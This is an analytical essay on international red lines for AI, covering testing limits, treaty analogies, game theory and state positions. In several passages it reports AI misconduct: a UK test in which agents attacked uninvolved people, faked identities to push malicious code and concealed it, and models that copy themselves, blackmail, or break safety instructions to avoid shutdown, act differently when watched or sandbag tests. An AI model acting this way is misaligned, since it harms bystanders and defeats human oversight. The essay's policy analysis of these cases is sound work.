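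Suppose researchers test a model in a sealed environment and let it find engineers' plans to delete it. In three runs out of 100, it copies itself to what appears to be another server, but no copy leaves the laboratory. The model would have crossed the red line under the Beijing wording, because it is able to copy itself without approval, but it would not yet have broken a rule that covers only behaviour in the outside world.

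Even if the model never copied itself in 100 runs, the usual statistical rule allows a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model can't distinguish the two. The London workshop's report notes that researchers have already seen advanced models behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Users also search deliberately for ways around a model's safeguards, so they may find failures that random testing would miss.

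Treating every bad test result as a violation would give developers a reason to test less. It would be more sensible if a bad result triggered duties, such as reporting it to a regulator and withholding the model, and only failing to meet them counted as a breach. OpenAI's safety framework does something similar for hacking. If a model reaches a critical level of ability, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But by then the dangerous model already exists, so someone could steal it or the laboratory may fail to contain it. In the testing incidents that became public in July 2026, AI agents acted against real systems and people.

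### Too vague to enforce or too narrow to matter

Critics of red lines can use these cases to argue that each government would interpret a broad limit, such as a ban on "substantial" help with weapons, to suit itself. They can also argue that a precise limit would leave out most of what makes AI dangerous.

Good evidence supports the first half. Jackson and colleagues observe that company safety frameworks use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. Schwab and colleagues recorded 127 prohibitions in their twenty jurisdictions, and none defined the level of ability that would trigger it. Only one covered help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered offensive hacking. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 included no way to detect a breach. Negotiators would therefore have few existing rules to copy for the most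 severe dangers.

A ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions is fairly clear, and the United States and China endorsed the principle in 2024. But the ban would permit a system that detects incoming missiles and recommends a launch to a president who has a few minutes to decide. Guterres told the Security Council in November that bringing AI into nuclear command systems at all is "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

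Precise numbers help only if someone can measure them in time. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold specifies the harm but gives testers no way to determine whether a model could cause it.

The best answer to the dilemma is to combine a broad ban with precise thresholds, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The convention treats any toxic chemical, including those not yet invented, as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Separate rules apply to listed chemicals such as nerve agents. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of them a year for medical or other research without declaring it. Larger amounts require a declared facility that inspectors can visit, and no country may hold more than one tonne in total. Amounts under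 100 grams can still be dangerous, but the threshold sets the point at which laboratories must report and gives inspectors something to check.

An AI agreement could copy this arrangement by banning models that substantially help to make weapons and setting a test score above which a developer must declare its model and let outsiders examine it. A high score would not prove a violation, and a company that had deliberately built a weapon-making tool would break the ban whatever its score. According to the Global Call, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has begun listing ways people could misuse AI for chemical weapons, which might help in designing such tests. But a model's abilities are harder to measure than a quantity of nerve agent, because a test score depends on the questions and on how hard the testers try, and a model might deliberately do badly.

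Biological weapons are a closer comparison, and a less encouraging one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it sets no quantity limits and provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years. A broad ban based on purpose, without thresholds or inspections, did not stop a government determined to cheat.

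Research rules in the United States are more specific. In 2004 an expert committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven types of experiment that should receive special review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. Jackson and colleagues consider the framework that grew out of the committee's report the most technically mature attempt to govern dangerous abilities by thresholds. The categories describe what an experiment would make possible, and a limit on an AI model's abilities has to do the same. Regulators could apply them fairly directly to the biology model by asking whether it could help someone carry out any of the seven types of experiment.

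However, Fink's list identifies experiments that need review, and most of them are not forbidden. A committee may approve an experiment if the expected benefits justify the risk. If an AI treaty used similar categories, a committee would probably have to review the vaccine model too, weighing the lives saved by vaccines against the chance of an attack. Red lines are supposed to make such weighing unnecessary, so they would cover only the few models whose release no safeguards or benefits could justify.

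## The argument for shared international rules, premise by premise

A government that believes some AI model should never be released can ban it at home without asking anyone. The case for acting together has five premises:

1. Some AI could cause severe or irreversible harm.
2. The harm crosses borders, so one country's rules cannot contain it.
3. Competition makes restraint costly for whoever goes first.
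4. Voluntary restraint does not remove that cost.
5. A workable agreement is possible.

The conclusion is that states should make such an agreement. The first two premises give them a reason to want common limits, and the next two explain why goodwill is unlikely to produce them. Someone who accepts the danger but rejects premise 3 could expect each country to adopt sensible rules on its own.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made part of this argument in *HRC 63* (2026), his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. He shared the concern of industry insiders that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity". He considers an AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. At a minimum, he wants the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree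 on red lines, with independent verification. Türk named no particular system, but *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that both examples have precedents. The Hugging Face hack involved an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test environment, and more than one developer has published tests in which a model resorted to something like blackmail.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he warned in July that governments and the public will steadily lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps progressing before common rules exist. This reason would hold even if AI never caused a catastrophe, but it is a weaker reason for a strict ban, because governments could gain more say through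 much milder rules.

### How strong the evidence of severe harm is

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. The panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) came out in July and represents a "broad consensus", which means no member has to endorse every point. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, both support the Global Call for AI Red Lines, so they were not neutral about what governments should do. But the range of members makes it hard to dismiss the findings as the work of campaigners.

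The panel was most definite about what AI can already do. In hacking, for example, a frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month, but fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. Both projects were defensive, but the same ability is useful to attackers.

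The panel was nearly as definite that safety methods are weak. It found that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share.

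The panel was much more tentative about catastrophe itself. It wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but the panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the actual size of this risk. Its mandate excluded military AI, so the report leaves out one of the main ways AI could kill people.

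Premise 1 requires only that severe harm is possible, and the panel's findings support that. How much governments should give up to prevent the harm depends on its probability, which nobody knows. Testing models before release takes little enough effort and money to be justified even if the danger is small. Stopping frontier development would mean giving up a great deal, so it needs better evidence. By the time governments have that evidence, it may be too late to act on it, a problem the panel calls an "evidence dilemma".

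#### The British test in July 2026

The most concrete new evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to complete tasks such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

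In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

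AISI had made this behaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear to the agent that the task had no permitted solution. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly but still went beyond them.

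It is also unclear how far the agent believed its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. In a companion post, AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much safer they are outside a test.

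The incident shows that an agent may deceive and attack strangers, without being asked to, in order to finish a task. But the attempt to corrupt one software project was far less serious than a catastrophe, and a few events under unusual conditions can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI adds that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human, since no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

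#### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think much of the alarm rests on a mistaken picture of AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They think AI may well transform society, but that it is a mistake to treat it as a separate species that could become superintelligent. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. On catastrophic risks, he writes, "We have work to do but we're on track."

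Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Their disagreement is mainly about the remedy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they favour resilience, which means preparing society to adapt and to withstand harm whatever its source. For instance, a government could help hospitals repair their software faster to protect against AI-assisted hacking. It could also monitor sewage for new pathogens and stockpile masks to prepare for an engineered virus. These measures also work against human hackers and natural pandemics, and a government can take them without any other government's agreement.

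The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. It also disputes that developers can manage the risk just by controlling AI systems from outside, without making sure the systems have the right aims. If AI develops much faster than hospitals can update their computers, efforts to build resilience will come too late.

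Narayanan has since attached a condition to his view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems recursively improving themselves (Narayanan, 2026). He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because many supporters of red lines also worry about recursive self-improvement. The UN panel reports that developers use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress and make a loss of control more likely.

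He gave the talk before AISI discovered what its agents had done, and both sides could claim the incident as support. Those who favor resilience could point out that it worked as intended, since a maintainer caught the malicious code and a member of the public who suspected it opened it safely in an isolated environment. Their critics could reply that the agents invented a false identity to get past a safety check, which electricity cannot do.

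### Why one country's rules may not be enough

Some of the harms could reach any country. A virus spreads with travellers, an AI agent can attack a hospital on another continent, and open-weight models are available almost everywhere. In a report on AI and human rights, Türk's office recommended more international cooperation to deal with cross-border risks and prevent gaps in regulation, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

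The British incident shows how many countries one test can involve. A British agency tested models from two American companies, and the agents then acted through a public platform against people who could have been anywhere. A law in the maintainer's country would not have prevented it. But Britain could have prevented it on its own by requiring tighter limits on internet access during tests, and AISI is now introducing such limits.

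So premise 2 is truer for some countries than for others. Most countries can't protect themselves by regulating their own developers, because they have hardly any. The UN panel cites an estimate that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States could therefore stop a large share of frontier development by passing a law, and the United States and China together could stop most of it. The difficulty for these two is that if only one of them acts, developers in the other could continue.

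Premise 2 is also false for many of the harms that the ethical guidelines address. When a housing office treats its tenants unfairly because of a biased score, the victims live in the same country as the people responsible, and national law can deal with the harm. Other countries may have good human rights grounds to object, but they don't need a treaty to protect themselves.

### The price of going first

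Competitors can lose ground by showing restraint, even when everyone would prefer it. The UN panel warned of a "race to the bottom" between companies and countries, and thought rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could help avoid one. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show when such a race would happen.

Suppose two states each decide whether to race ahead with a dangerous kind of AI or hold back. The first number in each pair shows how good the outcome is for state A, and the second shows how good it is for state B. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

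| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Game theorists say racing "dominates". Both states race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to restrain doesn't solve it, because each state still does better by breaking its promise.

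A penalty can remove the incentive to race. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a state that races, and a state they catch suffers a penalty F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. The expected penalty for racing is then qF. If its rival restrains, a state expects 5 − qF from racing and 3 from restraint, so racing is no better once qF reaches 2. If its rival races, the state expects 1 − qF from racing and 0 from restraint, so racing is no better once qF reaches 1. Restraint therefore dominates once qF is at least 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be at least 4. If they catch one in ten, it has to be at least 20, which is four times the payoff from racing alone.

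When enforcement is weak, with qF between 1 and 2, a state does better to race if the other restrains, and to restrain if the other races. The likely result is that one state races while the other restrains, so a poorly enforced treaty could produce the outcome that cautious governments fear most.

No world police force can impose F, so other states would have to impose it, for example through trade restrictions. F could also be the loss of future cooperation. Suppose the two states face the same choice repeatedly, and each restrains until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that breaks the agreement gains 2 once, but loses 2 in every later round. It does at least as well by restraining if there is at least a 50% chance of another round each time. This works for ordinary rivalries, such as those over trade, but fails if the first state to develop some kind of AI would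 gain a permanent lead, because no later round would matter.

#### A game of trust

The result changes completely if racing alone is less attractive than shared restraint:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain too, since 4 is more than 3. A races only out of fear that B will. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, A expects 4p from restraining and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing. Restraining is therefore at least as good for A as racing when p is at least 50%.

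In this game, states need reassurance more than punishment. Inspectors would help mainly by showing each state that the other was holding back. Even a declaration might help if it convinced each side that the other meant it, whereas the same declaration would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

#### Which game fits AI

The answer depends on how dangerous each state thinks racing is to itself. If racing in the first game brings a probability c of a disaster that leaves both states with −10, a state that races alone expects 5(1 − c) − 10c, or 5 − 15c. This is less than 3 if c is above about 13%. But if the rival is racing, the disaster threatens both states whether or not the second one races. As long as a second racer adds little to the danger, racing is still better than falling behind. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a game of trust, in which each state prefers to hold back if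 the other does and to race if the other races.

Two governments can also face different games. If one puts the danger at 20%, it expects only 2 from racing alone and would gladly hold back if the other did. If the other puts the danger at 5%, it expects 4.25 and will race whatever the first does, so the worried government will probably race as well. Evidence for the first premise therefore also matters here, because persuading the sceptical government of the danger would make an agreement much easier to keep. That is a good reason to have scientists from rival countries assess the evidence together.

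AI probably involves both games. Loss of control looks more like the game of trust, because a state that lost control of its own system would be among the first victims. Offensive hacking looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, because a state can use a lead in hacking against its rivals with little danger to itself. AI that helps terrorists make a pathogen fits neither game very well. Hardly any government would gain from it, but some might tolerate the risk for the sake of an open-weight industry that brings in money and influence.

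The games leave out that states can restrain themselves partly, that there are more than two states, and that governments often do not control what their companies build. But the games do show that premise 3 is strong when a lead is valuable and the danger falls mainly on others, and much weaker when a competing state expects to suffer too.

### A six-week delay and an antitrust suit

In late November, Dario Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

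In a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026). One would expect a small effect when a single company pauses, because its competitors continue and so does much of its own research.

This supports premise 4, though less directly than it seems. Anthropic delayed training to make its own model safer, not to hold back the whole industry, and six weeks of security work could be very useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived elsewhere on almost the same date. The estimate also measures the benefit to the world, whereas premise 4 concerns what the company loses. That could include sales and a stronger position against competitors, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily measure the loss.

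The delay also counts slightly against premise 3. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company would pause alone. Anthropic may have expected some private benefit, such as a better reputation or fewer expensive failures. Or it may have been trying to change its rivals' expectations. That makes sense in a game of trust, where a sacrifice by one side gives the other some reason to believe that the first will hold back. If other developers follow with delays of their own, premise 4 will look weaker.

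Companies could share the burden by pausing together, but competition law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

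The subscribers may well lose. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, but it doesn't forbid several executives from expressing the same opinion in public, so the court would need evidence of an actual agreement. The suit can still discourage cooperation, since company lawyers may advise against any meeting about a joint pause. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test results, but it might not be enough for an agreement to stop training, which looks much more like an agreement to limit production.

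A law that required the pause would largely solve this problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. That is an argument for national law, but a treaty becomes necessary only if the national law would leave domestic companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Premise 3 then applies again, with states in place of companies. Premise 5 then depends largely on q, since states can't punish racing they can't detect.

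### Objections to global rules

Even if all five premises are true, an agreement could do more harm than good. It might delay useful inventions, give too much power to whoever enforces it, or give dishonest states an advantage over honest ones. It might also include more states than necessary, if a few could achieve most of the benefit by themselves.

#### Lost benefits

The UN panel calls the potential benefits of AI "enormous" and gives many examples. AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over three million researchers use the results. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease and, together with existing clinics, has saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. A treaty that had stopped these systems would have done serious harm.

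However, each is a specialised system for a single task, and the panel found that such systems are producing measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture. A limit on the most dangerous general-purpose models would affect almost none of these specialised systems. It is harder to know what discoveries future frontier models might have made possible without the limit.

The losses could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier model would lead to a treatment that saves a million lives a year, and that a treaty delays the treatment by six months. The delay would lead to 500,000 deaths. Counting only lives, the treaty would be justified if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by at least 0.05 percentage points. Someone who thinks it would reduce the risk by a whole percentage point will readily accept the delay, while someone who thinks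 the disaster is practically impossible will see 500,000 people dying for nothing. The panel's report can't settle this, because it doesn't estimate the probability.

This objection is therefore much stronger against a general halt than against narrow limits. A long ban on training larger models could delay many useful discoveries, while a rule against models that help untrained people make biological weapons might delay very few.

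#### Concentrated power

A treaty could give a few states a permanent advantage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other parties from acquiring them. An AI treaty that let the present leaders keep their models and stopped everyone else would have a similar effect, and would also affect medicine and business. An international regulator that could stop any model in the world would be another danger. It might protect established companies, come under the control of a powerful government, or make a mistake that no other regulator could correct.

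This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They warn in their original essay that trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If safety depends on a few companies guarding their models, one theft can defeat the whole system. One failure does much less damage when safety depends on thousands of hospitals and water companies defending themselves.

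But power over AI is already concentrated. Türk complained that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over it. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15%. It warns that this concentration could undermine democratic accountability. Without a treaty, the owners of these systems will decide most questions about them, and other governments will have little influence. So the objection is best taken as advice on how to design an agreement. The leading states should face the same limits as everyone else, and no single body should do all three jobs of writing the rules, inspecting for violations and deciding on punishments.

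The objection remains strong against an agreement that only a world regulator with power over every data centre could enforce. Many people would reasonably regard that regulator as the greater danger.

#### An advantage for cheaters

Dishonest states might break a treaty that honest ones would obey, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. Critics conclude that an AI agreement would only slow down the countries that the world should want in the lead.

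Suppose that in the first game, one state keeps the agreement and its partner secretly cheats with probability x. The honest state's expected payoff is 3(1 − x), compared with 1 from an open race, so the agreement is better for it as long as x is below two-thirds. The state can therefore accept some risk of cheating, because without the agreement it would face a race, not honest restraint on both sides.

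The result depends on how bad it is to be cheated. If the honest state's payoff from falling behind is −10 instead of 0, its expected payoff is 3 − 13x, and the agreement is better only when x is below about 15%. A government that believes a rival with superior AI could defeat it permanently will insist on very reliable inspections, whereas one that would lose only some export markets can accept much weaker ones.

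This is another reason to prefer rules about things that are hard to hide. A secret violation that needs an enormous data centre is less likely to succeed than one that needs a few researchers with a modified open-weight model. An agreement can also let honest states continue defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own software, so that they lose less if someone cheats.

#### A small coalition instead of a global treaty

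A global treaty may be unnecessary because so few countries build frontier AI. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The UN panel notes that at several steps in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, including ASML in Europe for the most advanced chipmaking machines, TSMC in East Asia for making the chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them. An agreement between the United States, China and the few places that dominate the supply chain could cover most frontier development.

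Members of smaller groups also find it easier to trust each other. If each member has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90% for two members but only about 36% for twenty. This difference matters most when one violator is enough to cause the disaster, and less when each additional member that holds back reduces the risk a little.

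One main weakness of a coalition is that it might not last. If training a dangerous model becomes much cheaper, countries outside the group will be able to do it, and developers could move there to avoid the rules. The members could respond by restricting trade with countries that have not joined, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with ozone-damaging chemicals. Access to chips, or to the members' own models, would be a strong incentive to join.

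The other weakness is legitimacy, because a few rich or powerful states would decide which models everyone else may have. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Poorer countries might accept limits on bioweapon tools without much complaint, but they would have good reason to resist rules that also kept them from building their own AI industries. They could ask for access to safe models, or for a vote on later changes, in return for their support.

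A coalition is probably the better way to begin, at least for limits on development, because including the states that could break the agreement matters much more than getting a large number of signatures. Türk's minimum is close to this, since he asked for red lines among the countries that host or supply AI, rather than among all 193 UN members. But a coalition of allies that left out China would not solve the problem in premise 3, because the members would be restraining themselves while their main competitor raced, and each would have a reason to leave.

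## Where states disagree and what they have agreed so far

Together, the United States and China could limit most frontier development, and in 2026 their governments took some first steps. In September they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, their presidents agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. Other governments have signed declarations at a series of summits. None of these agreements or declarations yet sets a binding limit on dangerous AI.

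Governments hold back from international AI rules for different reasons. Some disagree about values, such as how to weigh individual rights against social stability or economic development. Others have competing interests, such as in chips or military advantage. Some might accept a rule but not the body that would make or enforce it. Negotiators need to know which objection is the real one. Narrowing a treaty can avoid a conflict over values, and inspections or trade concessions can ease a conflict over interests, but none of these measures will satisfy a government that rejects the body itself.

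### Rights, stability and development

The European Union has written individual rights into its AI law. The stated purpose of the AI Act, in Article 1, includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. European leaders also want growth. At the Paris summit in February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen defended the Act as a single set of safety rules for the whole EU and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment.

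China's leaders put more weight on social stability and national sovereignty. Their 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and ban content that undermines national unity or social stability. The same year, China's Global AI Governance Initiative called on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Chinese diplomats can therefore endorse human control of AI while treating censorship as a domestic matter.

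The Trump administration talks more about freedom for companies and freedom of speech. Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also promised that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship.

For many poorer countries, the first concern is development. Xinhua reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at November's summit in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She said participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

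Differences over values are most damaging to proposals about how governments treat their own people. Suppose a treaty banned cameras that identify individuals in a crowd. A European regulator might see the cameras as a threat to the right to protest, and a Chinese official might see them as a way to keep order. Inspectors couldn't settle the disagreement, because both officials would agree about what the cameras do. UNESCO avoided this problem in its non-binding sentence against mass surveillance by leaving the term undefined.

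Values are a much smaller obstacle to a ban on AI that helps make biological weapons, since hardly any government wants a pandemic.

### Technological leads and chips

The American government wants to keep its lead in AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump hesitated to go further because he did not want new safeguards to make the United States lose that lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view, given in November, that a lead for American laboratories is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a treaty that slowed American developers would create a danger unless it slowed Chinese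 ones at least as much.

China is trying to catch up with the United States in AI. After the September summit its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He also said that fairness between them meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". A limit that froze both countries at their present level would preserve the American lead, so Chinese negotiators would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

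Bessent has given no sign that he would offer this. He said the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200, which he described as second-tier. He also said Chinese buyers have ordered few as the country builds its own chips, and he thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making them. A government with such a large lead could slow down a little and still stay ahead, but it may also see no reason to bargain.

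Poorer countries' main interests are money and computing power. When the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, Guterres told delegates that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. Participants in Bridgetown made a more specific proposal that governments, businesses and philanthropies share regional pools of the processors used for AI.

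This conflict should be easier to settle than the one between the United States and China, which can't both be ahead. A rich country can pay for a computing centre in the Caribbean without losing its lead.

### The UN, a few powers or each state

The United States objects to the UN as a forum, even for fairly mild measures. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel, which can't make rules, an overreach of the UN's mandate.

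Yet the same administration talks to China directly. This suggests that it objects less to discussing AI risks with other governments than to doing so in a forum where 193 states have an equal voice.

China says the UN should be the main channel for international AI governance. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. A year later it proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. China risks little by supporting the UN, since most members are developing countries that share its interest in wider access to technology, and General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are not binding. Agreeing to let UN inspectors into its data centres would be a greater risk.

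The EU has relied mainly on laws that foreign companies must follow to sell in its market. It has also joined the Council of Europe's AI convention and takes part in the UN's work. Developing countries tend to prefer the UN because they have votes there and are often absent from smaller groups. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance with the UN at its centre.

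Countries have equal votes in the General Assembly but not equal influence. Guterres acknowledged in Bridgetown that the institutions of global governance "correspond to the reality of the world in 1945" and need reform, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A country may support a UN agreement and still worry that the permanent members of the Security Council would dominate it.

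The table gives the disagreement that probably does most to block each of six proposals.

| Proposal | Main disagreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring and mass surveillance | Values | Some governments regard these as legitimate ways to keep order |
| Limit on training the most capable models | Interests | The United States fears losing its lead, and China fears never catching up |
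| Required sharing of test results between rivals | Interests | Results may reveal what a model can do or how to attack it |
| Global Fund for AI | Interests | Rich countries or companies would have to pay |
| UN risk framework with independent oversight | Who decides | The United States rejects global governance of AI |
| Ban on AI that helps make biological weapons | Who decides | States share the aim but would have to agree on who tests the models |

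Even if the United States accepted a small group of powers as the forum for negotiating a limit on AI training, it would still have to decide whether it was willing to slow down AI development.

### What each summit required

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not legally require them to prevent that harm.

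About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. In his speech at the summit, US Vice President JD Vance mainly attacked heavy regulation. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Signing would not have legally bound either country, but critics could have quoted the statement against them, which is one of the few ways soft law can put pressure on a government.

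A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The declaration focused on access to AI and its economic benefits, and its accompanying initiatives were voluntary. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Paris declaration, could therefore endorse this one without accepting any limit on AI. The declaration attracted broad support more easily partly because it avoided the subjects on which states disagree most.

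#### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The General Assembly created the UN's Global Dialogue as a regular forum for all its members, so it depends less than the summits do on which country offers to host next. It will meet again in New York in 2027. But it can only hold discussions, and its mandate covers only civilian AI, which excludes the military questions that Trump and Xi took up in November.

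Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities. On safety, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks. This comes close to what many supporters of a treaty want, but he didn't give a threshold or propose who would do the verifying.

His red lines were about human rights. He said AI must never strip people of their dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in justice, healthcare and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide". The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 drew quite different red lines, against AI copying itself and helping with weapons of mass destruction. So two governments could both tell the UN that they support red lines without agreeing on a single rule.

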